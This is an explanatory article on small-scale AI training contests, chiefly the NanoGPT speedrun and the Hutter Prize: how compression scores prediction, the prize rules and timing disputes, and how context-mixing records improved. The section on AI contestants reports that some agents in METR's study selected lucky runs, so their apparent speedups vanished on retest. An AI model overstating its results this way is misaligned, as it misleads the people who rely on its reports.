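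OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions, a high turnout for so short a contest. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed 2,037 of the submissions. The 14 per cent improvement cannot be converted into a compute-equivalent gain, because that would require the baseline's loss at larger budgets. The baseline was also a starting kit for entrants, so beating it is weaker evidence of progress than beating a well-tuned older method. Good ideas can still move between contests. The correction to attention in the May 2026 speedrun record had also scored well in Parameter Golf, and djdumpling had looked for ideas on that contest's leaderboard, among other places.

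### AI systems as contestants

AI companies now use this kind of work to test their models. Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. It reported a speed-up of about 3-fold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. These are the company's own measurements, and the task runs on CPUs, not on the chips developers use for large models. A 52-fold gain is possible only if the starting code is far from the best available, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would improve a program experts have already optimised.

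The speedrun provides such a program. METR counted four records up to March 2026 that the contest credits jointly to an AI system and a person. All four were real improvements, but none was among the deeper ideas. One system found that a setting had had no effect in the compiled program for months, which nobody had noticed. Nobody has published how many attempts failed or how closely people guided these systems.

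For its July study, METR ran AI agents on their own, starting from record 78 (85.56 seconds). It compared them with people by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The horizons in six runs were between $0 and $3,000. Human work costs about $2,500 per 1 per cent improvement, so $3,000 buys a gain of about 1.2 per cent, or one second. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs, because the agents had selected lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs. METR thought its set-up was wasteful, but expected that a cheaper one would not raise the maximum gain by much.

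Agents have done better on the optimiser track, which counts training steps and ignores how long each step takes. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two agents that made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, against a human record of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, and depended on methods that people kept posting during the contest. When the researchers allowed only new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

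A larger test in August removed the agents' internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, all starting from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human claim, which the organisers had not yet accepted, was 2,600 steps. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in almost nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap to the human claim, and Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920, closing 54 per cent. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so small differences between models mean little. The better models repeated borderline experiments and removed components that no longer helped.

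None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning components resembled published ones that the models could have learned about in training, so agents without internet access did not necessarily rediscover them. The agents' results also depend heavily on the task. Prime Intellect cites another test, NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents took about 2.7 days and recovered less than 10 per cent of the progress humans had made in five months.

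### Which gains carry over to large models?

Muon is the clearest success. Developers of much larger models, including the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that he has also merged many speedrun improvements into nanochat, the public model that matches GPT-2 for about $73.

Scaling up the whole speedrun program gives a more direct test. When Jordan applied the January 2025 methods to a 350-million-parameter model, the time to reach that model's target fell from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes. That is a 12-fold speedup, compared with about 15-fold for the small model. In an earlier trial, the October 2024 version, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-2's largest model on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline. The cost fell 2.5-fold, while the same version had trained the small model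 more than 3 times as fast. Most of the gain carried over in both trials, but the largest models have hundreds of times as many parameters as either model tested.

Some of the gains can be expected to disappear in other settings, because entrants tune their programs for one model size, one target and one test text. Jordan concedes that certain tricks, such as capping the size of the network's outputs, are unlikely to work at scale. The rules also allow a model to use a longer attention window on the test text than it used in training, which lowers the loss without improving the training. One entrant did this in two records in September 2025. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compared the contest to a hobbyist learning to grow common bacteria more efficiently, and doubted that it would help well-funded companies. Muon is a strong counterexample, but it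 is only one case. Small contests also cannot detect methods whose gains appear only at scale.

A program's time also depends on the machine. djdumpling found that the program behind record 80 took 85.9 seconds on a rented machine with eight H100 chips, about four seconds longer than the official record at the time. That gap is larger than the 0.6 seconds by which the new record improved on the old one. Entrants can compare two programs only by running both on the same machine, because even nominally identical machines can differ in speed.

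Speed on one machine is also a poor measure of how many operations training takes. Parker Whitfill estimates, in an analysis cited by METR, that training a model like GPT-2 became 707 times as fast on fixed hardware between 2019 and 2026. Whitfill and Hans Gundlach both put the gain in FLOP efficiency at only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, which compounds to between 27- and 41-fold over seven years. The remaining factor of about 20 came from running the chips faster, mostly through software that existed before the contest began. The yearly gain in FLOP efficiency is well below the 2.8-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated from published language models, even though the period includes almost two years in which dozens of people competed to improve this one program.

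## What does the Hutter Prize measure, and why compression?

Unlike the NanoGPT speedrun, the Hutter Prize limits running time and records a file size, which is closely related to a loss. Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, launched the prize in August 2006 with a fund of 50,000 euros. Contestants write programs that recreate a fixed piece of the English Wikipedia byte for byte, and the smallest total size wins. Until 2020 the text was enwik8, which has 100 million bytes. Hutter then raised the fund to 500,000 euros and switched to enwik9, the first billion bytes of the same Wikipedia dump, dated 3 March 2006.

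### From predictions to file size

A compressor gives short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. If a model gives the next symbol a probability p, the ideal code for that symbol is log2(1/p) bits long, which is also the model's loss on that symbol. A symbol with a probability of 15/16 takes 0.09 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10.

No code for a single symbol can be 0.09 bits long, so arithmetic coding produces one code for the whole text. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first symbol, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and so on. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities of the actual symbols. The code is a binary fraction inside that interval. If the interval has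 width w, the fraction needs about log2(1/w) binary digits, which equals the sum of log2(1/p) over the symbols in the text, where p is each symbol's probability.

In this example, a text contains only the letters a and b, and a model estimates the probability that the next letter is a as (a's so far + 1) / (letters so far + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2 and updates after each letter. The table shows the coding of aaaaaaab, with a always assigned the lower part of the interval.

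| Letter | Probability the model gave it | Cost in bits | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0 to 1/2 |
| a | 2/3 | 0.58 | 0 to 1/3 |
| a | 3/4 | 0.42 | 0 to 1/4 |
| a | 4/5 | 0.32 | 0 to 1/5 |
| a | 5/6 | 0.26 | 0 to 1/6 |
| a | 6/7 | 0.22 | 0 to 1/7 |
| a | 7/8 | 0.19 | 0 to 1/8 |
| b | 1/9 | 3.17 | 1/9 to 1/8 |

The ideal code lengths of the eight letters add up to 6.17 bits. The binary fraction 0.0001111 is 15/128, or about 0.117, which lies between 1/9 and 1/8, and it stays in that interval whatever digits follow. The seven digits 0001111 therefore identify the text, where a plain code of one bit per letter would take eight. To decompress, the program runs the same model. Because 0.117 is in the lower half, the program writes an a and raises the probability of another a to 2/3. Because 0.117 is also in the lower two-thirds of that half, it writes another a, and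 it continues this way until it has written eight letters.

The coder rounds up to a whole number of bits only once, at the end of the text. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney (2006) puts the code within one bit of the ideal length, and a bit or two is negligible on enwik9. Fraser (2026) called coding a solved problem in *The Hutter Prize*, a talk at the Technical University of Munich. Contestants therefore compete almost entirely on the quality of their predictions.

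### Charging for the program

If only the compressed text counted, a contestant could store all of enwik9 in the decompressor and submit an empty archive. The prize therefore adds the size of the programs:

total size = size of the programs + sum of log2(1/p) over the whole text

In the Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter describes two useless extremes. A model that gives enwik9 a probability of 1 codes it in zero bits, but the model has to contain the file. A model that treats all texts as equally likely needs only a very short program, but it doesn't compress the file. Statisticians call the search for the best balance between these extremes the minimum description length principle.

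The parameters of a trained network count as part of the program. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, which would take 124 MB at one byte each, more than the entire 2024 record (110.8 MB). Entries can avoid this by starting with an untrained model that predicts each piece of text and then learns from it, as in the example above. The decompressor can learn the same thing from each piece it recovers, so the entry doesn't need to store the parameters.

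The result is the sum of losses throughout learning, including the poor predictions at the start, whereas language model papers report the loss after training. The prize also needs no separate test text, because each piece of enwik9 is new to the model when the model predicts it, and anything the contestant put into the program beforehand adds to the total size. Ho and colleagues had to sort their models by whether the models had been trained on the test text.

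In the current rules of the Hutter Prize, the size is

S = size of the compressor + size of the self-extracting archive

The self-extracting archive is a program that prints enwik9. A contestant may instead submit a compressor, a decompressor and an archive separately, but the decompressor then normally counts twice. The first formula also counts the decompressor's code twice, because the compressor must contain that code to write it into the archive. If a separate decompressor counted only once, a contestant could hide the compressed text inside it and submit a dummy compressor.

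An entry from 2021, Byron Knoll's cmix-hp, makes a good example because Mahoney (2021), in *Re: HKCP Time*, listed the size of every file.

| Part of cmix-hp | Bytes counted |
|---|---|
| Compressed text | 113,591,263 |
| Program, counted twice | 238,392 |
| Compressed word list, counted twice | 156,254 |
| List that puts related articles next to each other | 200,076 |
| Headers | 24 |
| Total | 114,186,009 |

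The programs and lists make up about half a per cent of the total. The compressed text comes to 0.909 bits per byte, which is the model's average loss on enwik9 after some rearrangement of the text.

Hutter regards the compressor as the part that learns. The judges run it under the same limits as the decompressor, which rules out compression by hand or on a supercomputer. If the compressor's size didn't count, a "compressor" could ignore enwik9 and print an archive prepared elsewhere.

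### How well people predict English

In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published an experiment in which people guessed a text one character at a time, from an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. He counted how many guesses each character took. Characters that people nearly always guess on the first try carry little information. But the counts don't show how probable each character seemed to the guesser, because a first guess can be right whether the person is certain, as with a u after a q, or only slightly prefers one letter to another. Shannon could therefore give only a range for the information in English text, from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character.

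In 1978, Cover and King had people bet on the next character, since the size of a bet shows how likely the person thinks that character is. They got an upper limit of 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney suspects this is too high, because people overrate unlikely events. He estimated about 1 bit, near the middle of Shannon's range, by playing Shannon's game with computer models whose true loss he knew.

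At Shannon's lower and upper estimates of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, a billion characters would take 75 MB and 162.5 MB. *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) noted that no program had yet reached 1.3 bits. The 2024 record is 0.89 bits per byte, well below Shannon's upper estimate but still well above his lower one.

This comparison is loose, because enwik9 differs from the text Shannon used. About a quarter of it is tables, links and other markup, and its capitals and punctuation take extra bits to encode. A long run of nearly identical articles about American towns, apparently generated from census tables, takes very few bits. Mahoney (2006), in *About the Test Data*, tested the effect of these differences by stripping enwik9 down to 27 characters, which left 71 per cent of it. For most of the best compressors, the compression ratios on the cleaned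 and original text were within 3 per cent of each other. Contestants have since had many years to tune their programs to the markup, so the gap may be wider now.

A human score on enwik9 would be interesting, but not directly comparable with an entry's. Shannon's guessers already knew English from a lifetime of use, while a contestant must either include such knowledge in the program, which makes it larger, or have the program learn it from the file. A participant in the online thread *I wrote a program to filter out the junk* raised this objection, and it seems right. Nobody has measured a human score on enwik9, since the betting tests took several people several hours for a single sentence.

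### The shortest possible program

The smallest possible entry would be the shortest program that prints enwik9, and the length of that program is the file's Kolmogorov complexity. The first thousand digits of π, for example, look random but have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can calculate them. The choice of programming language changes a file's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the file, since a program in one language can include a translator for another.

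No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every text. If one could, a second program could use it to search all possible texts in order and print the first whose complexity is at least 10,000 bits. If the second program is shorter than 10,000 bits, this is a contradiction, because no program that short can print a text of that complexity. Otherwise, replacing 10,000 with a large enough number gives the same contradiction, because the rest of the program stays the same and a few more digits barely lengthen it.

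Each record is therefore an upper bound on the complexity of enwik9, and nobody could confirm that a record was unbeatable. Failing to compress a file is weak evidence that it can't be compressed. Mahoney's example is a billion zero bytes encrypted with the password "foobar". A very short program could print the result, but finding that program would require guessing the password or breaking the cipher.

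Complexity in this sense also ignores running time. In Hutter's most extreme example, if simple computable laws govern the universe, a program of perhaps a few kilobytes could simulate the universe and print the copy of enwik9 it contains. The prize needs a time limit to exclude such programs. A milder option from theory is to add a penalty of one bit for each doubling of the running time. Hutter calculated that this would penalize a program taking 30 days only 21 bits more than one taking a second, so he chose a fixed limit instead.

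### The case for compression as a test of AI

Mahoney starts with tasks that need a language model. "Recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound almost the same, so a program that transcribes speech has to take into account that people are far more likely to say the first. Translation and reading scanned text also require estimating how probable a piece of text is, as does compression.

He then extended this to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose the machine knows the probability P that people would produce any given text. It can then work out how likely a person is to give each answer to a question:

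P(answer, given the question) = P(question followed by answer) / P(question)

If the machine picks its answers with these probabilities, the judge can't tell it from a human. Mahoney argued in 1999 that perfect compression is harder than passing the Turing test. A machine with a somewhat wrong distribution can still pass by always giving the most likely answers, but any error in the distribution lengthens the compressed text.

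Hutter's reason for choosing compression comes from decision theory. In 2000 he described AIXI, an ideal agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. He assumed only that a computer could simulate the environment. AIXI considers every program that would have produced its observations so far and weights a program of n bits by 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Short programs dominate the calculation, and finding short programs that reproduce past observations is compression.

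AIXI isn't computable, for much the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity isn't. According to Mahoney, Hutter proved that a version limited to programs of l bits and t steps takes time proportional to t × 2^l. With programs of only 100 bits, 2^l is already about 10^30, so AIXI explains why prediction matters but isn't a practical method. AIXI also chooses actions as well as predicting, while a prize entry only has to predict one file.

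### Is a better compressor more intelligent?

An old objection to using compression as a test of intelligence is that people are intelligent but can't compress text. Mahoney answers that compression consists of prediction and coding, and that people are good at prediction. They fail at coding because the decompressor must reproduce the compressor's probabilities exactly, and a person's estimates shift from one moment to the next. Computers can repeat a calculation exactly. This answer seems sufficient, since only prediction has anything to do with intelligence.

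Mahoney argued that reproducing the exact wording of a text takes few extra bits. He was answering the objection that people remember the gist and discard the wording, so exact reproduction seems to reward the wrong thing. If there are 1,000 ways to write a sentence, specifying one of them takes log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. At the 2024 record's rate, a sentence of 100 characters takes about 89 bits, so the wording would be roughly a ninth of the total, and this applies equally to all contestants. Judging whether a program had kept the gist would need human readers, whose verdicts would vary.

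The arguments for compression concern perfect compression, while the prize pays for gains of a per cent or two. A perfect model of human text could pass the Turing test, but it doesn't follow that a program whose output is 1 per cent smaller understands more. A bit saved on a timestamp counts as much as a bit saved by knowing some history. Fraser pointed out that winning programs often exploit formatting and the habits of English Wikipedia, and that nobody knows whether they win by learning syntax, meaning or layout. He also suspected that a deep model of meaning would add more to the program's size than it saved in the compressed text.

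Hutter disagrees, at least about the long run. He grants that entrants tune their programs to enwik9, but expects the major gains to come from programs that learn the rules of language from the file, because writing thousands of rules by hand isn't worthwhile. As an example, he gives a passage about web page code with twelve words blanked out. A reader without English can fill in a few by matching patterns. Another requires counting, since the text says how many kinds of reference there are and then lists two, and a few require specialist knowledge. The example shows that understanding saves bits, but not how much of the saving in a typical record-setting entry comes from understanding.

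Bowery (2006) announced the contest in *Introducing the Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge* and called it a "rigorously validated measure" of machine intelligence, which is more than the arguments can support. Mahoney wrote in the same month that it was not known whether his own benchmark, which uses the same text, would lead to AI. The later *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* accepts the theory but argues that counting model size when the text is so small excludes the models that matter today.

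### The rules and the award

The compressor and the decompressor must each run on an ordinary Windows or Linux computer with at most 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of temporary disk space, without a graphics chip or any other source of data. The limits are based partly on what contestants can afford. One of the most successful early entrants had no computer with enough memory, so he cycled 7 or 8 km to use one and did most of his testing on 5 MB of the file.

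A program need not work on any file except enwik9. Contestants must publish documented source code under an open-source licence, with an explanation of the ideas behind it. Hutter added this requirement when he enlarged the contest in 2020, because earlier winners had kept their code private and others couldn't build on it. The public has at least 30 days to test and comment on each submission before Hutter decides whether to award the prize, which he is not legally bound to pay.

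The award is

award = Z × (L − S) / L

where Z is the fund of 500,000 euros, L is the previous record and S is the new size. The improvement must be at least 1 per cent, which makes the smallest award 5,000 euros. In September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll cut the record from 112,578,322 bytes to 110,793,128:

(112,578,322 − 110,793,128) / 112,578,322 = 1.586 per cent

Multiplying this gain by the fund gives 7,929 euros. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists an award of 7,950 euros, evidently because the organisers first rounded the gain to 1.59 per cent. Bowery (2024) calculated and published the percentage in *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix* when the comment period opened.

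After each award, L falls to the new record but Z stays at 500,000 euros. Three successive gains of 1 per cent therefore pay 15,000 euros, about 150 more than the same reduction in a single entry. To collect the extra money, a contestant has to space the entries out, because anyone who beats their own record within 30 days forfeits the earlier claim, and a rival may set a record in the meantime. If contestants compressed enwik9 to about 43 MB in steps of 1 per cent, the fund would pay out 500,000 euros in total, but that size is far below even Shannon's lower estimate.

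### The time limit

Each program must finish within 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on Geekbench 5, a commercial test that times processors on a set of standard tasks. The two official test machines have these limits:

- an Intel laptop with T = 1427: 70,000 / 1427 = 49 hours
- an AMD desktop with T = 1310: 70,000 / 1310 = 53 hours

These scores are for a single core, one of the several processing units on a chip. The rules also list higher scores for several cores, but with the laptop's four-core score of 4667 the time limit would be 15 hours, and few programs speed up enough on four cores to make that worthwhile. Predicting text one symbol at a time is particularly hard to divide among cores, so in practice entries run on one.

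Dividing the time limit by T is meant to give everyone the same amount of computation on any machine, but in June 2021 the judges found that it doesn't quite do so. The limit was then 50,000/T. Artemiy Margaritov had submitted a program called Starlit, and Knoll submitted cmix-hp ten days later.

| Program | Machine | T | Limit then (hours) | Limit now (hours) | Time to compress (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
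| Starlit | A computer belonging to a friend of Hutter | 835 | 60 | 84 | 67 |
| Starlit | Mahoney's laptop | 1427 | 35 | 49 | 48.3 |
| cmix-hp | Mahoney's laptop | 1427 | 35 | 49 | 52.6 |

Starlit exceeded the time limit by 12 per cent on the slower machine and 38 per cent on the faster one. It would have needed a limit of about 56,000/T to pass on the slower machine and about 69,000/T on the faster one. A program that spends much of its time fetching data from memory doesn't speed up in proportion to a general benchmark score.

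Hutter let the 67 hours count as an exception. In July he decided to relax the limit permanently to 70,000/T, partly to reconsider cmix-hp. Starlit then passed on Mahoney's laptop with less than an hour to spare, and later won. Knoll reported that he could make his program 5 per cent faster and still beat Starlit by 1 per cent, but not 10 per cent faster. The new limit gave all later contestants 40 per cent more computing time, so sizes from before and after the change were achieved under different time limits.

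### Programs that crash on one machine

In August Mahoney tested a newer version of cmix-hp. It recreated enwik9 correctly but took more than 52 hours each way, still over the 49-hour limit. In October James Bowery, another judge, ran a slightly different version on the AMD machine. Compression took 44 hours of processor time, within that machine's 53-hour limit. It had taken about 50 hours on the laptop, which should have been the faster machine based on the Geekbench scores. But the program crashed at the end of compression, and the archive crashed after recovering 90 per cent of the text. The entry isn't among the prize's listed winners.

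Some of these crashes were harmless. The instructions for *cmix-hp* warn of an error message at the end of compression that doesn't affect the result, and Mahoney saw it on his laptop before the archive decompressed perfectly. Bowery's failure during decompression was real. He blamed a bug in LLVM, the software that turned the source code into a program for his processor. Removing an old accelerator card made the crashes come much later in the run but didn't stop them. In 2024, Bowery reported in *Guidance for new contestants* that every winning program since Starlit had crashed on this machine. He added that a program's length varies slightly with the processor it is built for, which can change the payout.

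He advised renting a standard machine from a cloud provider so that anyone could repeat the test on the same configuration. Timings on a private computer can be inaccurate for trivial reasons. Mahoney found that decompressing enwik8 took 12.5 hours with his laptop's lid shut, when he had expected 5.

Even if the program doesn't crash, it can produce the wrong output on a different processor. Decompression works only if the model calculates exactly the same probabilities as it did during compression, and one small discrepancy can garble everything that follows. Many processors have fast instructions for approximate division, whose results can differ slightly between designs. *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission, uses these instructions and includes a three-second check that the processor returns the expected values. The values match on two generations of AMD chips. If the computer has an incompatible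 version of a basic system library, the program refuses to start rather than risk writing a wrong file.

By August 2026, entries were arriving at 30 times the earlier rate, according to Bowery's *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* (2026). He had begun testing a tool that rebuilds each submission, runs it in a sandbox, measures its time and memory, and proposes a score for the judges to review. The tool accepts a separately verified single-core Geekbench 5 score, and judges can rerun a disputed entry with nothing else running. Bowery stressed that the tool changes none of the rules. He hoped it would let the prize handle the extra entries without requiring contestants to rent cloud machines, since the prize has always tried to stay open to people with more skill than money.

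## How far have the Hutter Prize records moved, and why?

Hutter has paid eight awards since 2006, four for enwik8 and four for enwik9. The table combines the two record lists on the Hutter Prize site. Each list starts with the baseline that the first winner had to beat.

| File | Date | Program | Contestant | Total bytes | Bits per byte | Award (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | March 2006 | paq8f | Matt Mahoney | 18,324,887 | 1.466 | Baseline |
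| enwik8 | September 2006 | paq8hp5 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 17,073,018 | 1.366 | 3,416 |
| enwik8 | May 2007 | paq8hp12 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 16,481,655 | 1.319 | 1,732 |
| enwik8 | May 2009 | decomp8 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 15,949,688 | 1.276 | 1,614 |
| enwik8 | November 2017 | phda9 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 15,284,944 | 1.223 | 2,085 |
| enwik9 | July 2019 | phda9 1.8 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 116,673,681 | 0.933 | Baseline |
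| enwik9 | May 2021 | STARLIT | Artemiy Margaritov | 115,352,938 | 0.923 | 9,000 |
| enwik9 | July 2023 | fast-cmix | Saurabh Kumar | 114,156,155 | 0.913 | 5,187 |
| enwik9 | February 2024 | fx-cmix | Kaido Orav | 112,578,322 | 0.901 | 6,911 |
| enwik9 | September 2024 | fx2-cmix | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 110,793,128 | 0.886 | 7,950 |

The enwik8 record fell 16.6 per cent in eleven and a half years, and most of the fall came early. Between 20 August and 25 September 2006, Rhatushnyak submitted six successively smaller entries, raising his gain over the baseline from 2.6 to 6.8 per cent. By May 2007 the record was 10 per cent below the baseline, and the next 7 per cent took more than ten years.

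The enwik9 record fell 5.0 per cent between July 2019 and September 2024, or about 1 per cent a year. It fell faster towards the end, by almost 3 per cent in the 14 months after fast-cmix. Each of the four new records improved on the previous one by between 1.0 and 1.6 per cent, probably because a contestant who has passed the 1 per cent minimum and keeps working instead of submitting risks losing to a rival.

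The awards add up to 37,895 euros, but the prize site lists a total payout of 29,945. The difference equals the latest award of 7,950 euros, so the site's total is probably out of date. STARLIT's award is larger than the formula gives. Its gain of 1.13 per cent was worth about 5,660 euros, and the technology news site Slashdot reports that a bonus for the time since the previous record raised this by 60 per cent.

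### A larger file and a larger fund

When Hutter switched to enwik9 in 2020, the file and the prize fund both grew tenfold, so the same percentage gain paid ten times as much. Rhatushnyak's 6.8 per cent gain in 2006 earned less than half as much as the 1.59 per cent gain in 2024.

Results on enwik8 and enwik9 are not comparable. A program that learns as it reads predicts badly at first, and those early errors add less to the average bits per byte of a longer text. In Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a public ranking of compressors on the same text, phda9 1.8 needed 1.20 bits per byte for enwik8 and 0.93 for enwik9. Some of the difference may come from enwik9's long run of near-identical articles about American towns.

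Knowledge stored in the program also takes up a smaller share of the record when the file is larger. A 100,000-byte word list is 0.65 per cent of the last enwik8 record but 0.09 per cent of the latest enwik9 record.

The amount of computation used also varied between records. The prize site estimates running times on a 2 GHz Pentium 4 for entries up to 2010 and on a 2.7 GHz Intel i7 for entries since 2017. Decomp8 took about 9 hours on the older chip and phda9 about 5 hours on the newer one, which could do far more in an hour, so part of the 4.2 per cent gain between them probably came from better hardware. The three latest records also benefited from the longer time limit that Hutter introduced in July 2021.

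### Mixing hundreds of predictions

All the programs in the table use context mixing, which Mahoney developed in his PAQ series of compressors. They predict the text one bit at a time with many small models, each using a different part of the preceding text as its context. One model may use the last three characters, another the current word and the one before it, and another the character directly above in a table. Each model records which bits followed its context earlier in the file and turns the record into a probability for the next bit. Knoll (2014) listed PAQ's results on an older set of test files, whose compressed size fell 40 per cent, from 992,902 bytes with P5, a forerunner from 2000, to 595,586 bytes with a version from March 2007.

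A mixer then combines the probabilities. If model i gives the next bit a probability p_i of being 1, the mixer converts p_i to a score s_i, multiplies it by a weight w_i, adds up the results for all the models and converts the sum back to a probability p:

s_i = ln(p_i / (1 − p_i))

p = σ(w_1 × s_1 + w_2 × s_2 + …)

Here σ is the same function as in the vision formula. Once the program knows the actual bit, 0 or 1, it adjusts each weight, using a small learning rate r:

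new w_i = w_i + r × (bit − p) × s_i

Suppose two models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and each has a weight of 0.5. The scores are 2.20 and 0.41, so the mixture is σ(1.30), or 0.79. If the bit turns out to be 1 and r is 0.1, the weights rise to 0.547 and 0.509, and the same two predictions would now give 0.80. If the bit is 0, the weights fall to 0.327 and 0.468, and the first falls more because that model was more confident. A mixer can also keep separate sets of weights for different situations, such as prose and tables, so that a model can have a large weight in one and a small weight in the other.

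The mixer is a very small neural network. In *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks*, Bellard (2019) observed that the best compressors were based on neural networks but used them mostly in this way, to combine statistics from many hand-coded models.

Knoll's cmix follows the PAQ design with many more models. In early 2014 it did only slightly better than PAQ4, a version from 2003, but every prize winner since STARLIT has built on it. Fx2-cmix mixes 461 models, including an LSTM that learns to predict the next byte while the program reads the file. A small LSTM is a weak compressor by itself. Mahoney lists the program lstm-compress at 174.0 million bytes for enwik9, more than 50 per cent above the prize record. An LSTM still helps in a mixture because it can pick up patterns that models that count exact contexts miss.

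### Rewriting the text first

Before the models run, the programs rewrite the text to make it easier to predict. They replace common words with short codes from a dictionary, which in fx2-cmix has 44,515 words. Together with some changes to Wikipedia's markup, this shortens enwik9 from 1 billion bytes to 934 million. A model that predicts from the last six bytes can then use several words of context instead of one.

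STARLIT, named for "sorting articles by similarity", also reordered the articles to put related ones together. In the original file, an article about a chemical element may follow one about a football club, and the models have adapted to other subjects by the time another element comes up. Sorting makes recent statistics more useful.

*fx2-cmix* (Orav and Knoll, 2024) used a language model to improve the order of the articles. The model turned each article into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its content, and a second program reduced each list to a single number. Orav and Knoll sorted the articles by that number, grouped neighbours into clusters and kept the original order within each cluster. They then moved certain kinds of page, such as image pages, to the end by hand. The language model had learned from text outside enwik9, but the prize counts only the resulting article order, which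 takes 201,043 bytes.

The file sizes that Orav and Knoll published show what each part of the entry costs:

| Part of fx2-cmix | Bytes in the compressor | Bytes in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | 140,332 | 140,332 |
| Compressed dictionary | 100,088 | 100,088 |
| Compressed list of articles | 201,043 | 0 |
| Compressed text | 0 | 110,111,245 |
| Total | 441,463 | 110,351,665 |

The code figures are what remains after subtracting the other parts, and they agree to the byte. The archive can omit the list of articles, presumably because each article has its own number in the Wikipedia dump and the decompressor can sort by that number.

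The two published sizes for fx2-cmix differ because Hutter counts both columns of the breakdown, which gives 110,793,128 bytes, while Mahoney counts only the compressed file and whatever is needed to unpack it. This archive unpacks itself, so Mahoney leaves out the compressor's 441,463 bytes and lists it at 110,351,665 bytes.

### Faster code and larger models

More models usually give better predictions but take longer to run, so the time limit restricts how many a contestant can use. Faster code makes room for more. The documentation of *cmix-hp*, Knoll's unsuccessful entry from 2021, compares three versions of the program with STARLIT on one computer:

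| Program | Running time (hours) | Total bytes |
|---|---|---|
| STARLIT | 44.1 | 115,321,369 |
| cmix-hp, version 1 | 45.4 | 114,085,434 |
| cmix-hp, version 2 | 41.9 | 114,157,289 |
| cmix-hp, version 3 | 42.8 | 114,130,141 |

The only change from version 2 to version 3 was the addition of two mixers, which made the run 2.1 per cent longer and the total size 0.024 per cent smaller. At that rate, a 1 per cent reduction in size would take about 86 per cent more time. Two mixers are a small sample, and other additions may reduce the size more for the same extra time, but this result shows why contestants work so hard on speed.

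Some of cmix-hp's improvement over STARLIT came from using disk space in place of memory. Knoll gave the program one very large model that predicts from up to 25 preceding bytes and kept the model's data on disk, because the rules allow ten times as much disk as memory. Fx-cmix and fx2-cmix do the same. According to their documentation, this writes enough data to disk that it can shorten the life of a solid-state drive.

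Saurabh Kumar won in 2023 mainly by speeding up the code of earlier entries. His win brought the prize record down to roughly the size that Knoll had reached two years earlier with the third version of cmix-hp, which failed the judges' tests. Kumar's total was 26,014 bytes larger than Knoll's.

In *Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix wins €5187 Hutter Prize Award!*, Bowery (2023) answered the complaint that Kumar's work was mere optimisation. Citing Hooker's hardware lottery, he argued that faster methods on general-purpose processors could suggest new hardware designs. Kumar's work is clearly algorithmic progress when measured by running time on a given machine, but when measured in FLOP, only the changes that removed arithmetic count.

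### Wikipedia's layout and English grammar

Orav used the time saved by faster predictors for more elaborate contexts. *fx-cmix* replaced an older PAQ component with a model that detects links, tables, columns, lists, quotations, brackets and templates. The program changes its contexts by position, so it can use the column inside a table and the preceding words in a paragraph. It also switches off some predictors depending on the last character or the current bracket, which improves compression.

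In fx2-cmix, Orav and Knoll gave the models some grammatical information. Dictionary codes shorten the text but hide the spelling of words from the models, so the program decodes them into a separate buffer of plain text. A stemmer then strips word endings and classifies some words as articles, conjunctions, prepositions and so on. The program keeps four streams of recent words. One has every word in the current sentence, while others leave out articles, conjunctions and similar words. In "the king and the queen", such a stream puts "queen" directly after "king", which makes it easier for the models to learn that the two words occur together.

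Orav and Knoll report that the new word classes brought large improvements. To free up running time for them, they removed seven predictors of one kind, six of another and three mixers, and made the mixers skip weight updates when the error was small. The finished program took about 65 hours on a computer where the limit was 68 hours.

Hutter expected the major gains to come from programs that learn the rules of language from the file, not from rules written by hand. Fx2-cmix made the largest gain on enwik9 so far, partly by using word classes that its developers defined by hand. These were a few broad classes rather than thousands of detailed rules, so the result is only modest evidence against his view.

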